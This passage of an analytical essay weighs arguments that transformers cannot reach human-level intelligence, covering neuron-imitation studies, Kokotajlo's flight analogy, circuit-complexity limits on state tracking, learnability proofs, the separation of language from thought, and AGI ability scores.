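Someone can accept that chips could do everything neurons do and still think a transformer has the wrong structure. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections between them, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* (2025). A transformer with 100 billion parameters has a thousandth as many adjustable connections, but scaling could remove this difference in size more easily than any other difference.

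Other differences would remain in a bigger transformer. Signals in the brain travel in loops, while in one pass through a transformer they only move up through the layers. Chemicals called neuromodulators spread through brain tissue and change how whole networks behave over seconds to minutes. The neurobiologist Mac Shine told Quanta Magazine that "you would have no idea where to put that in a neural network". The brain also keeps changing its connections, whereas a transformer's parameters normally stay fixed after training.

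The brain runs on about 20 watts, or about 3,200 kilowatt-hours over eighteen years. Comparing this fairly with a computer's energy use is hard because it is unclear whether evolution should count as part of the brain's training. Energy use affects how much an answer costs, but it limits which questions a machine can answer only if the machine would need more energy than anyone can supply.

### What it takes to imitate one neuron

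An artificial neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the total. A neuron in the cortex receives thousands of inputs along branches called dendrites, which do some processing before the signals reach the cell body.

*Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (Beniaguev, Segev and London, 2020) measured how much more a real neuron does than an artificial one by training artificial networks to imitate a detailed computer model of a rat neuron. Each network received the same inputs as the model neuron and had to predict, to the millisecond, when the neuron would fire. A network with a single hidden unit could almost perfectly imitate a textbook neuron, which simply adds up its inputs and fires at a threshold. The detailed neuron was much harder to imitate. Ordinary fully connected networks failed, and the network that succeeded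 had seven layers with 128 channels each. It also accounted for 94.6% of the variation in the neuron's voltage.

Much of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, which make the effect of an input depend on neighbouring inputs. When the researchers removed them, a network with one hidden layer was enough to imitate the neuron, according to ELSC's *Paper of the month*, a summary from the researchers' own institute. Human neurons seem to be even harder to imitate. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* reports that networks of the same size imitated a human neuron less accurately than a rat one.

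So comparing parameters with synapses one for one is misleading. But the seven-layer network reproduced what the neuron did using ordinary artificial units, which means a designer can make up for the neuron's complexity by adding more units. People who cite the experiment against AI tend to leave this out. How many more units are needed depends on the design. The seven-layer network belonged to a type that needed millions of parameters, while *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (2023) describes a model with slowly fading memory that matched the same neuron with fewer than ten thousand.

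Copying a brain's 86 billion neurons at ten thousand parameters each would take 8.6 × 10^14 parameters, about nine times the number of synapses. At a million parameters each, it would take a hundred times as many. These figures are rough, and a machine that only has to do the same tasks as a brain may not need to copy it neuron by neuron.

### The argument from thousands of mechanisms

Simple Heart's *Why Brains Beat AI* argues from the number of differences between brains and AI. An introductory neuroscience textbook describes hundreds of mechanisms of brain function, and there are probably thousands. Modern AI mostly uses one of them, the adjustable connection. The essay concludes that progress in AI may stall if intelligence depends on more than connections. It also emphasizes that brains rewire themselves, which may be necessary for creative leaps, and that they evolved to learn from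 other brains, so one person can build on another's discovery.

The argument from brain structure depends on whether a machine needs the brain's mechanisms to reach human-level intelligence. No one disputes that brains have these mechanisms, but listing them doesn't show that a machine needs them, or that it needs more than a few.

The essay is partly a response to Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster and former OpenAI researcher who warned that AI could start an unstoppable chain of events by 2027. Kokotajlo had already replied to arguments of this kind in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, which asks what the brain would look like if a simple neural network ten times its size could do everything the brain does. He answers that it would look exactly as it does now.

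Evolution selected against simple but wasteful brain designs. A brain ten times larger would need ten times the energy and could not get through the birth canal. A childhood ten times longer would give an animal more experience to learn from, but would also give predators more time to kill it. Evolution therefore favoured specialised circuits and instincts that saved neurons and learning time, and with millions of animals over millions of generations it could produce them. Kokotajlo adds that much of the brain's complexity may have nothing to do with ability, since a clever animal that didn't care about survival or reproduction would leave no descendants.

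An observation supports one hypothesis over another only if it is more likely under the first. Suppose we start with even odds on whether a simple design is enough for human-level intelligence. Suppose also that we would be certain to find a complicated brain if a simple design is not enough, and 99% likely to find one if it is. Finding a complicated brain then lowers the probability that a simple design is enough from 50% to 49.7%.

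Kokotajlo says that to improve the argument, a sceptic has to pick a particular property and show both that AI needs it and that researchers won't find it, or a substitute, soon after they have enough computing power. This is the fourth premise from the beginning of this debate, and counting mechanisms doesn't support it. One example he considers good is that people learn from far less data than machines do, and that running a company or an army may require this ability because there is too little data to learn those jobs slowly. The example didn't convince him, but he accepted that an argument of this form could work.

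### Birds and aeroplanes

Kokotajlo compares AI with flight. In the 1890s, nobody fully understood how birds steered, and a sceptic could have listed many things birds did that machines couldn't, such as flapping, soaring for hours and repairing their own wings. People built aeroplanes anyway, without most of these abilities. Kokotajlo and a research assistant collected data on engines' power-to-weight ratios and found that powered flight began at about the time engines matched bird muscle. He suggests that network size and training length might play the same role in AI.

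The comparison is less helpful as a forecast, because flight had a clear measure of success and AI does not. Anyone could see whether a machine with a pilot on board stayed in the air, but human-level intelligence covers many faculties, and a machine could be far ahead of people in one and far behind in another. Kokotajlo also deliberately leaves open how to measure size and training time, so it is hard to say when a network has matched the brain. These problems don't make the argument from complexity any stronger, because birds would have been just as complicated if flight had been hard to measure.

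Another objection is that engineers did learn from birds. Kokotajlo had heard that the Wright brothers succeeded because they studied birds and tested designs in wind tunnels. He answers that this explains who invented the aeroplane, but engines explain why it was invented in that decade. He may be right, but one case can't establish it. Knowledge about gliding was improving in the same years as engines, so we can't tell from the date alone which had been holding flight back. He calls the case weak evidence and would like to see others.

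AI has borrowed from brains as well. The idea of a network of simple units came from a theory of neurons, and networks that recognise images take their layered structure from studies of the visual cortex of cats. *Brains, Planes, Blimps, and Algorithms* suggests that older chess programs were like airships, which fly on a principle birds don't use, while neural networks are like aeroplanes, which have wings as birds do. Hurt, in *AI and the Human Brain*, quotes the view that the most biologically inspired models have performed best, but The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* points to the transformer as a counterexample, since it is very powerful and very unlike a brain.

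The flight analogy also doesn't show that transformers in particular can reach human-level intelligence. Kokotajlo says that Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine would not have flown even with an engine a hundred times more powerful. More power made it easier to find a design that worked, but it didn't make every design work. If he is right, the brain's complexity is no reason to think human-level AI is difficult, but it is still an open question whether the transformer is more like the Wrights' machine or Leonardo's.

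### When a difference in structure limits function

A structural difference limits what a machine can do if some task requires the missing structure and the machine has no practical substitute. In the neuron experiment, adding more units substituted for dendrites. Some neuroscientists are looking for substitutes for brain chemistry. Srikanth Ramaswamy of Newcastle University thinks adding biological detail would greatly help networks reason, but he told Quanta Magazine that this doesn't require actual chemicals, because programmers can write algorithms that do the same job. His team found that networks learned better when their artificial neurons fired at different rates.

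Brains constantly rewire themselves, whereas a transformer's parameters don't change while it answers a question. Bui (2025), in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks*, argues that neural networks cannot reach general intelligence at any scale, partly because they are static and cannot restructure themselves. But the rule table of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, never changes either. The machine can still carry out any computation if it has enough tape, because it can write intermediate results there. Fixed rules therefore limit a machine only if it has nowhere to store such results.

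A transformer that has to answer immediately is almost in that position. It has the numbers its layers produce, but each layer can use only the results of the layers below it, and the number of layers is limited. Of the structural differences between brains and transformers, this one has the best mathematical argument that transformers lack something.

### Tracking a series of swaps

Suppose five people, A to E, sit in seats 1 to 5. They change places according to a list of instructions, and the task is to say who ends up where.

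| Instruction | Seats 1 to 5 afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start | A B C D E |
| Swap seats 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| Swap seats 2 and 4 | B D C A E |
| Swap seats 3 and 5 | B D E A C |
| Swap seats 1 and 4 | A D E B C |
| Swap seats 2 and 3 | A E D B C |
| Swap seats 1 and 5 | C E D B A |

A person with a pencil can do this easily, however long the list is. There are only 120 possible arrangements, so seven bits are enough to store the current one, as *Budget-Constrained Embodied Perception* (2026) points out for the same problem. A recurrent network could store the current arrangement in its running summary and update it after each instruction.

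Without writing out intermediate steps, a transformer can't work through a list of 1,000 swaps one at a time, because there are far more swaps than layers in the network. It needs a shortcut. With only two people, the order of the swaps doesn't matter, so the network can count them all at once and check whether the total is odd or even. There are more complicated shortcuts for three and four people. For five, nobody knows one that works with a fixed number of layers on lists of any length.

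The best available method combines instructions in pairs. Two swaps in a row amount to a single rearrangement, as do two rearrangements in a row. One layer could combine neighbouring instructions, the next could combine the results, and so on. This takes ten layers for 1,000 swaps, since 2^10 is 1,024, and twenty for a million. Any fixed number of layers is therefore too few for a long enough list.

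A chain of thought removes this difficulty. The model writes out the seating after each instruction, as in the table, so each new line depends only on the previous line and one instruction. A list of 1,000 swaps takes 1,000 lines, or about 5,000 tokens if each letter is a token. The model must be very accurate, though. If it has a 99.9% chance of getting each line right, it gets the whole list right only 37% of the time. At 99.999% per line, it succeeds 99% of the time.

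This puzzle is relevant to practical tasks. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) notes that following the characters in a story, analysing chess moves and running computer code all involve tracking a changing state. According to *M²RNN* (2026), tracking chess moves and evaluating programs are in general at least as hard as tracking five items.

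### The theorems and their assumptions

To prove theorems about the shortage of layers, researchers compare transformers with circuits. TC⁰ is the class of problems that can be solved by circuits whose number of layers stays fixed as the input gets longer, and whose number of gates grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. The gates can compute functions that depend on counting, such as whether most of their inputs are on. In NC¹, each gate takes only two inputs, but the number of layers may grow with the logarithm of the input's length, as it does in the method of combining pairs.

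The argument that a single pass is not enough has three premises:

1. Whatever a transformer can compute in one pass is in TC⁰.
2. Tracking five items is as hard as any problem in NC¹.
3. TC⁰ and NC¹ are different.

Therefore no transformer can track five items in one pass through lists of every length.

Merrill and Sabharwal proved the first premise for transformers whose numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the input's length. David Barrington proved the second in the 1980s. His theorem applies to every non-solvable group of rearrangements. *Structured Sparse Transition Matrices to Enable State Tracking in State-Space Models* (2025) explains that the solvable groups, which include all rearrangements of up to four items, are in TC⁰. Most experts believe the third premise, but nobody has proved it.

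*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that how much written steps add to what a transformer can compute depends on how the number of steps grows with n, the length of the input.

| Written steps allowed | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | At most the problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most what a computer can do with memory proportional to log n |
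| About n | Everything a finite-state machine can do, including tracking swaps |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly what a computer can do in polynomial time |

The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that a transformer can simulate any Turing machine if there is no limit on the number of steps.

The proof that written steps help has a transformer simulate a Turing machine, using its own text as the tape. For each step of the machine, the transformer writes one token recording the machine's state, the symbol it printed and the direction it moved. To take the next step, the transformer adds up the moves to find which square the machine has reached, then uses attention to look up the last symbol printed there. So TIME(t), everything a Turing machine can do in about t steps, is contained in CoT(t), everything a transformer can do with t written steps. In the other direction,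 a Turing machine can imitate the transformer in about t² + n² steps, where n is the length of the input, ignoring logarithmic factors. The time grows quadratically because each new token can draw on all the earlier ones.

Transformers can solve more problems if they can write more steps before answering. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026) proved in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* that if the number of steps is at least the input length n, raising it to any power above 1 makes some new problem solvable. For example, transformers can solve some problem with about n^1.01 steps that they can't solve with about n. The theorem doesn't imply that people care about any of these problems.

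These results concern what a transformer could compute with some choice of parameters, and don't show that training will find those parameters. The positive results also use an idealised form of attention, which shares its weight equally among the best-matching tokens and ignores the others, and a slightly modified way of rescaling the numbers between layers. They assume that the model has access to everything it has written. Real models have a limited context, but real computers have limited memory too, and we don't usually count that as a flaw. The amount of computation required is a more serious problem. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that even a polynomial number of passes through a large model may take too much computation to be practical.

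### How much the limit matters in practice

The limit on a single pass applies to lists of unlimited length, so it may only matter for very long inputs. If each round of combining pairs takes two layers, a transformer with 100 layers can do 50 rounds, which is enough for 2^50 (about 10^15) swaps, far more than any input contains. This may partly explain why GPT-2 could learn to track the pieces in real chess games, even though a fixed number of layers can't do so for games of unlimited length.

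In experiments, transformers fail much sooner than that. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) tests small, 275-million-parameter models trained directly on lists of 8 to 256 updates. When the lists included swaps, the transformers didn't fully learn even the lengths they had trained on. Recurrent models of the same size did, and the best still worked on lists about ten times longer. Depth alone can't explain the difference, since 256 swaps need only eight rounds. The transformers could probably have represented a solution but didn't learn it, whereas a recurrent network only has to learn to update its summary.

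The same benchmark includes four leading models from 2026: Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, and GPT-6 Sol and Luna. They did well when each instruction gave a variable a new value. On swaps, their accuracy fell to chance between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens of input. It also fell to chance on instructions such as "add 5 to x", where the total wraps around at some maximum. An idealised transformer can solve this second kind of problem in one pass at any length, so something other than the depth limit must cause that failure, such as small errors that accumulate or imperfect training.

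This is good evidence for the sceptics that feedback helps with a type of task that matters. The benchmark's developers found that many of the short Python programs they examined are, like the swaps, very sensitive to changes in intermediate values. But it isn't evidence of a permanent barrier, because a model that can run code could write a few lines of Python to track the swaps exactly. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) similarly proposes that the language model read each event while a separate component tracks the state. Developers can also add recurrent layers, and in the benchmark the hybrids of attention and recurrence did about as well as purely recurrent models.

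### The complexity results of autumn 2026

Several beliefs about which problems are hard were disproved in October 2026, so it is worth checking whether these theorems relied on them. The most important was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be true, grows exponentially with the number of variables. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026), in *Computational Complexity*, wrote about OpenAI's proof that the hypothesis is false, and in November they described it as defunct, along with two conjectures that many researchers had used to argue that certain faster algorithms were impossible. OpenAI also proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find approximate solutions. Aaronson (2026), in *Archive for the ‘Complexity’ Category*, describes how specialists examined that proof, including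 Subhash Khot, who proposed the conjecture.

The theorems about transformers use none of these. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was about how long a computer needs to solve 3-SAT, a very hard problem. Whether TC⁰ and NC¹ differ depends on whether circuits with few layers can solve certain easy problems, such as tracking swaps, which is easy for any computer that can go through the list. A faster method for 3-SAT does not make these circuits more powerful. Two papers from November 2026, the state-tracking benchmark and *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*, still treat the claim that the two classes differ as a conjecture.

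One could reasonably trust that conjecture a little less after an autumn in which experts were wrong about others. But if it is false, that would favour transformers, because the argument that they need written steps to track swaps would fail. The positive results about chains of thought don't depend on the conjecture, and neither does the hierarchy that Le and colleagues derived from a theorem proved in 1965.

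### Whether learning human behaviour is intractable

The 2024 proof by van Rooij and colleagues covers every method of learning from data. If their argument works, no change of design would help, including adding chains of thought or recurrent layers. They argue that no one could feasibly find the computation behind human thought by training on examples of human behaviour, though they don't deny that human thought is a kind of computation.

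They imagine an engineer who can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented, and can collect as many examples as she has time for. Each example consists of a situation and something a person might appropriately do in it. She only needs a program of limited length that chooses appropriate behaviour slightly more often than chance. If 10 of 1,000 possible actions are appropriate in a situation, for example, chance is 1%, and the program has to do slightly better than that.

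The proof compares the engineer's task with another problem, in which either a short program fits the data perfectly or no short program predicts it noticeably better than chance, and the task is to decide which. This problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would give fast methods for a huge range of problems that seem to have none, including 3-SAT. If the engineer had a fast learning method that always worked, she could run it on the data and test the resulting program on new examples. If the program beat chance, the data would be of the first kind, and if not, of the second. She would have solved an NP-hard problem quickly. Almost everyone believes that is impossible, so van Rooij and colleagues conclude that her learning method can't exist.

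The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in autumn 2026 doesn't undermine this step. It means 3-SAT can be solved faster than the hypothesis allowed, but the proof only needs 3-SAT to have no polynomial-time solution, and the refutation doesn't provide one. Whether NP-hard problems can be solved in polynomial time is the P versus NP question, which was still open in early December. The refutation does remove a reason for saying that the time needed for learning must grow exponentially. The proof supports only the weaker claim that this time grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size.

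The 2024 paper on barriers to such proofs identified a gap in this argument. The argument requires the engineer's method to work even for data constructed to be as hard to learn as possible, and human behaviour may be much easier to learn. Similarly, a learning method that could predict the output of any fast program would break modern encryption, so very probably no such method exists, but that doesn't mean a network can't learn to recognise handwriting.

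To repair the proof, its defenders would have to define human-like behaviour precisely enough to show that it is one of the hard cases. They would also have to account for real learning systems learning some patterns more easily than others, so that a method that fails on encrypted messages may do well on conversation. Nobody has done this, though the defenders can fairly answer that human behaviour is extremely varied and that nobody has proved it easy to learn either.

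Language models provide some evidence on the question because the proof sets such a low bar. If human conversation were one of the hard cases, we would expect learning systems to do hardly better than chance on messages of any length. But language models have learned from human text to reply appropriately to messages of thousands of words, and random replies would almost never be appropriate. No finite success contradicts the theorem, since it is about situations that grow without limit. However, people have finite lives and deal with situations of limited size, so a machine could match them without handling situations large enough for the theorem to matter.

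## The argument that language is separate from thought

Language models learn to converse by predicting text, but people do much of their reasoning in parts of the brain that do not process language. Benjamin Riley, founder of the venture Cognitive Resonance, based an argument against scaling on this fact in an essay for The Verge in late 2025. Landymore, in *Large Language Models Will Never Be Intelligent, Expert Says*, summarises the essay. Put as premises, the argument runs:

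1. In people, the system that processes language is distinct from the systems that reason.
2. Language models model only language.
3. Scaling a model of language produces only a better model of language.

Therefore scaling language models will not produce thought.

According to *The Larger Language Mistake*, a critical reply by rollofthedice2, Yann LeCun and the psychologist Alison Gopnik praised the essay, and a federal court decision cited it within days. Riley took his neuroscience from a 2024 commentary in Nature by Evelina Fedorenko of MIT and two colleagues.

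### How researchers isolate the language network

Functional MRI shows which parts of the brain become more active during a task. To find a person's language areas, researchers compare two tasks that differ in little except language. In one, the participant reads sentences such as "Nobody could have predicted the earthquake in this part of the country", and in the other, strings of pronounceable nonwords such as "bizby", "mape" and "wibron". These examples come from *Comprehension of computer code relies primarily on domain-general executive brain regions*.

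In *The Extended Language Network*, each sentence or list has twelve items, which appear one at a time for 450 milliseconds each. Participants see 48 sentences and 48 lists over two runs of about six minutes. Both tasks involve looking at letters and pressing a button, so subtracting one pattern of activity from the other removes those processes. The remaining activity reflects retrieving words, building grammatical structure and combining meanings. It occurs in areas of the frontal and temporal lobes, usually on the left.

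The same person then does other tasks, and the researchers check whether those areas respond. *The role of domain-general cognitive control in language comprehension* describes work in which only one of the language regions responded to arithmetic, working memory or tasks that require people to suppress a habitual response. These tasks strongly activated a different set of regions, the multiple demand network, parts of which lie beside the language areas. Fedorenko had expected some overlap, because sentences and complex thoughts both have parts nested inside larger parts. She told Scientific American that she searched for a region that handles such structures in both language and other kinds of thought, and found that none exists.

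Imaging can show that a region is active during a task without showing that it is necessary. Brain damage provides better evidence of necessity. *The multiple-demand system but not the language system supports fluid intelligence* (Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues, 2018) links the ability to solve unfamiliar problems to the multiple demand network and not to the language network.

### What people with severe aphasia can still do

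A large stroke can cause global aphasia, which leaves a person almost unable to produce or understand language. CARTA's *Language and thought are not the same thing* reports that people with this condition can still add and subtract, solve logic problems, think about what someone else is thinking, and find their way around.

MIT's *Separating logic and language* describes a test with two patients whose strokes had severely impaired their speech and comprehension. The researchers showed them pairs of number lists without verbal instructions. The patients had to work out the rule that turned one list into the other, such as reversing the order or dropping every number above a certain value, and then apply it to new lists. PsyPost's *neuroscientists reveal that logical reasoning does not require language* gives the researchers' conclusion in its title.

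Another experiment tested whether people need language to grasp what is happening in a picture. *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* reports on two people with global aphasia. Neither could name any pictures aloud, and in writing one named 24 of 60 and the other named 2. The study concluded that understanding events does not require the language network, although healthy people do use it. So language and thought are less separate in ordinary thinking than the arithmetic results suggest.

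Studies of larger groups of patients seem to be evidence against separating language from thought. Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues (2015) found in *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia* that patients whose language was more impaired also did worse on complex reasoning tests, including Raven's Matrices, in which people complete visual patterns. *Lesion-symptom mapping reveals differential relationships between language and precise versus approximate numeracy* notes that several case series link global aphasia to the most severe problems with numbers.

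A stroke that destroys the language areas often damages neighbouring areas too, so patients would tend to lose language and logic together even if the two networks worked independently. However, one person who has lost language but can still do logic is enough to show that an adult brain can do logic without language. *Neural basis of linguistic factors involved in thought* objects that people may use language silently in tests that contain no words, such as arranging pictures into a story. This objection is reasonable for healthy volunteers but weaker for people who have almost no language left.

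All these patients learned to reason while they still had language. *The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) points out that separate mechanisms in adults do not show that language and thought develop separately. Babies clearly think before they talk, yet children who gain access to language late are also late to develop social reasoning. The first premise is therefore well supported as a claim about adult brains, but it leaves open how much language helps to build the abilities that later work without it.

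### What predicting text requires

The second premise, that language models model only language, could mean that models learn only from text or that they learn only how language works. The first reading is true by definition, at least for early models, but it does not imply the second. Someone who takes a geometry course by post receives and sends only text, but has to learn geometry to pass. The second reading is a much stronger claim, and the brain studies did not test it.

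Suppose a training text contains "86 + 15 =" and the next token is "101". A model that spreads its probability evenly over the numbers from 1 to 999 has a loss of 6.9 on that token, while a model that can add and gives the right answer a probability of 99% has a loss of 0.01. Training therefore favours the model that can add. It also favours, less directly, any kind of reasoning that makes the next word easier to predict. Near the end of a detective novel, that reasoning may include eliminating suspects by deduction, guessing at their motives and working out whether a bullet could have come through the window.

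The brain's language network doesn't have to do arithmetic because neighboring regions can do it. A transformer has no other system to do it during pretraining, so its predictions get worse if its own layers don't. We therefore shouldn't expect a network that learns to predict text to be limited to the functions of the brain's language areas. rollofthedice2 makes the related point that two systems can be separate in the brain even though the output of one contains a lot of information about the other. The Nature commentary itself says that language reflects the sophistication of human thought.

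Riley also observes that people can still think without language, while a language model without language is nothing. rollofthedice2 replies that a brain without neural activity is nothing either. Taking away a model's text removes all its input and output, while aphasia leaves sight, hearing and movement in place, so the comparison is unfair.

Training may still have produced shortcuts instead of reasoning. Finding out requires examining particular models, and Fedorenko's colleagues made the best-known attempt.

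### Formal and functional competence

*Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2023) uses the brain research to divide linguistic skill into formal and functional competence. Formal competence is knowledge of the rules and patterns of a language. It lets a person write "are" rather than "is" in "the keys to the old, wooden kitchen cabinet are on the table", even though the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular. Functional competence is the ability to use language to do things in the world, which draws on logic, knowledge of facts, keeping track of a situation and understanding other people.

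They warn against assuming that whatever speaks well must think well, or that whatever thinks badly must be a bad model of language. They found that models had nearly mastered formal competence in English. Even a model trained on about as many words as a child hears scored 86% on a test of grammatical judgement, compared with 89% for people.

Functional competence was uneven. GPT-3 could add two-digit numbers but did poorly with three-digit ones. Models stated falsehoods, changed their answers when someone rephrased the question, and lost track of what existed, as in "Arthur doesn't own a dog. The dog is brown." In one kind of test, someone moves an object while a character is away, and the model must say where the character will look for it. Models that passed could score below chance if the story added that someone had told the character about the move.

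Riley's conclusion goes well beyond that of Mahowald and colleagues, who write that they "do not argue that functional linguistic competence is out of reach" for language-based models. They thought predicting words was probably not enough alone, and that models would need, or at least benefit from, separate mechanisms for language and reasoning. Developers could build in these mechanisms, or the mechanisms might emerge in training.

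Developers have since changed how they train language models. Fedorenko told Nautilus in *Do We Think in Pictures, Words, or… Code?* that GPT-2 wrote fluently but reasoned weakly, which showed that language can exist without much thought. She said current models also learn from other objectives, human feedback and huge amounts of computer code, which people process outside their language areas. Keller and Eisenmann report that by 2025, models trained to reason at length had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

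In a later reply to critics, Riley said his claim was that scaling up linguistic data will not be sufficient. This history gives that claim some support, since developers did add something else. But the narrower claim no longer supports a forecast about transformers, because developers can scale the other kinds of training too.

### Separate components inside models

If models had learned only language, they should have no parts that matter for reasoning but not for grammar. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), including Fedorenko, looked for such parts in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They used 46 tasks in four groups that correspond to separate networks in the brain: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning.

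To find the neurons behind a task, they gave the model pairs of nearly identical problems, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. For each neuron they calculated

score = (activation on the first problem − activation on the second) × gradient,

where the gradient measures how much a small change in the neuron would shift the model's preference between the two answers. A neuron with activations of 3 and 1 and a gradient of 0.5 scores 1. A neuron that responds equally to both problems scores zero, however active it is.

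The researchers kept the top 0.1% of neurons for each task. The sets for two tasks overlapped by 12.9% on average when the tasks were in the same group and by 3.0% when they were in different groups. The researchers then disabled each set by giving its neurons the activations from the other problem in the pair, and measured how much accuracy fell on the remaining tasks.

| Neurons disabled | Fall on other tasks in the same group | Fall on tasks in other groups |
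|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | Under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Disabling a model's language neurons caused grammatical errors but left its reasoning mostly unchanged. Disabling its physical-reasoning neurons led it to wrong conclusions, which it still expressed in well-formed sentences. This resembles the difference between a person with aphasia and one with damage elsewhere in the brain.

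Tasks in one group share vocabulary, so the neurons might only be tracking topics. GPT-2 provides a check because it represents word meanings but could not do the reasoning tasks. It showed a division between language and everything else, but not among the three kinds of reasoning. The finer division therefore seems to come with the ability to reason. The researchers selected tasks that the models could do and had not tested many of those tasks in people, so the match with the brain is partly a well-informed guess.

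An earlier study, *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025), found a less clear separation. It traced the circuits for ten tasks in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. On a scale where identical circuits score 1, the median overlap was 0.15 between two grammar or vocabulary tasks and 0.11 between one of these and a functional task. The grammar and vocabulary tasks therefore shared too little to form a unified language region. The two kinds of competence did separate when the researchers ran one task's circuit on another task. Han and colleagues used larger models, more tasks and a different way of selecting components, any of which could explain why they found sharper boundaries.

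A transformer could divide labour as the brain does and still process sentences differently. Infobae's *Un estudio con resonancias cerebrales encontró que los chatbots de IA no* (2026) reports a study in which 30 people read 108 sentences in a scanner. Some sentences used nearly the same words but swapped who did what to whom, such as who bit and who was bitten. Eight transformers represented these pairs as more alike than the participants judged them to be, and more alike than the participants' brain activity suggested. The models can still identify who bit whom when asked, so the study shows a difference in how they represent sentences but does not show that they are unable to tell the roles apart.

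The results from disabling neurons matter most for Riley's argument. They show that networks trained mainly on text contain parts that contribute to reasoning but hardly at all to grammar. So the separation of language from thought in the brain is no reason to think that models have only the parts for language. The tasks were fairly easy, though, so the results don't show how difficult a task the reasoning parts can handle.

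### What text leaves out

Riley's best reply is that text is an incomplete record of thought. People rarely write down what everyone knows. They are more likely to mention a pumpkin's colour when it is white than when it is orange, so a learner that counted words could get the usual colour wrong. Mahowald and colleagues cite this habit as a reason models struggled with common sense. Riley also points to what the philosopher Michael Polanyi called tacit knowledge, the things we can do but can't easily explain, such as riding a bicycle, playing an instrument or solving a jigsaw puzzle.

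Text also tends to record the results of thinking but not the process. A published proof, for example, seldom includes failed attempts. Kean, a researcher who worked with the two aphasia patients, says in MIT's account that logic needs more precision than language often has, and that language proceeds one word at a time, while weighing evidence may not.

These are good reasons to expect gaps, but a model can infer some unstated facts from what people do write. Few people write that pumpkins are usually orange, but many describe Halloween decorations, and a model that combines such clues can predict better than one that only counts mentions of each colour. rollofthedice2 similarly argues that a detailed enough description of cycling lets a reader infer much of what it involves. That seems right, but it is doubtful that the reader could then ride a bicycle.

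Reinforcement learning partly makes up for the attempts missing from written text, because a model that learns from its own attempts can find ways of searching that no author wrote down. It works best where a program can check the answer, and helps less with judgements that nobody can score reliably, such as whether a colleague's silence means agreement.

Riley also concludes that a model can only remix what people have written and will be "forever trapped in the vocabulary" of its training data. He thinks scientists make great leaps because they become dissatisfied with existing ideas, and that a model has no reason to become dissatisfied. rollofthedice2 answers that Einstein also built on earlier work, including Maxwell's and Lorentz's, and that dissatisfaction with a theory starts with noticing where it fails. A model that can find a contradiction has a reason to look for another theory,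 whether or not the contradiction bothers it.

Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, defends the sceptics differently. He argues that it is circular to treat signs of thought in language models as evidence of thought, because engineers built the models to produce those signs. This is a reasonable objection to tests that measure only whether a machine sounds human. It has little force against a correct proof, which a model can't produce just by sounding like a mathematician. Salvaggio accepts that models "certainly do things" and objects to calling the result intelligence, so his objection doesn't bear on how well they perform.

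If the reply about missing knowledge is right, models should perform worst at tasks that people learn by seeing and doing and write little about. But like LeCun's argument about text, the reply does not apply as it stands to a transformer that also learns from video, or from attempting jigsaw puzzles and seeing which pieces fit.

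## Abilities that language models are said to lack

Some critics of scaling say that language models lack particular abilities that people have. This is the easiest version of the claim to test, as long as the critic defines the ability by performance. For example, anyone can correct a model on Monday and see whether it repeats the mistake on Friday, whereas nobody knows how to check whether it "really learns".

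When a model gains an ability that critics said it lacked, how much of their claim is refuted depends on how the model gained it. If a larger model trained in the same way succeeds, more scale was enough. If success took a new kind of training, scale alone may not have been enough, but a transformer could still have the ability. If developers added something outside the network, such as a file of notes, critics can still say that the network itself lacks the ability, though a forecast about AI systems should include such additions. If success took a new kind of network, it refutes only the claim that no computer program could have the ability.

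Improvements in a model's abilities often have several causes. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of its new model, credits work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment together. Assuming the model is still a transformer in the broad sense, its successes are clearer evidence against the claim that no transformer could have these abilities than against the claim that scale alone can't produce them.

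### Ten abilities and a single score

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI by a list of ten abilities, with tests for each. They take the list from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of intelligence, which psychologists developed over about a century by studying which test scores tend to rise and fall together. Each ability contributes up to 10 points.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
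| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

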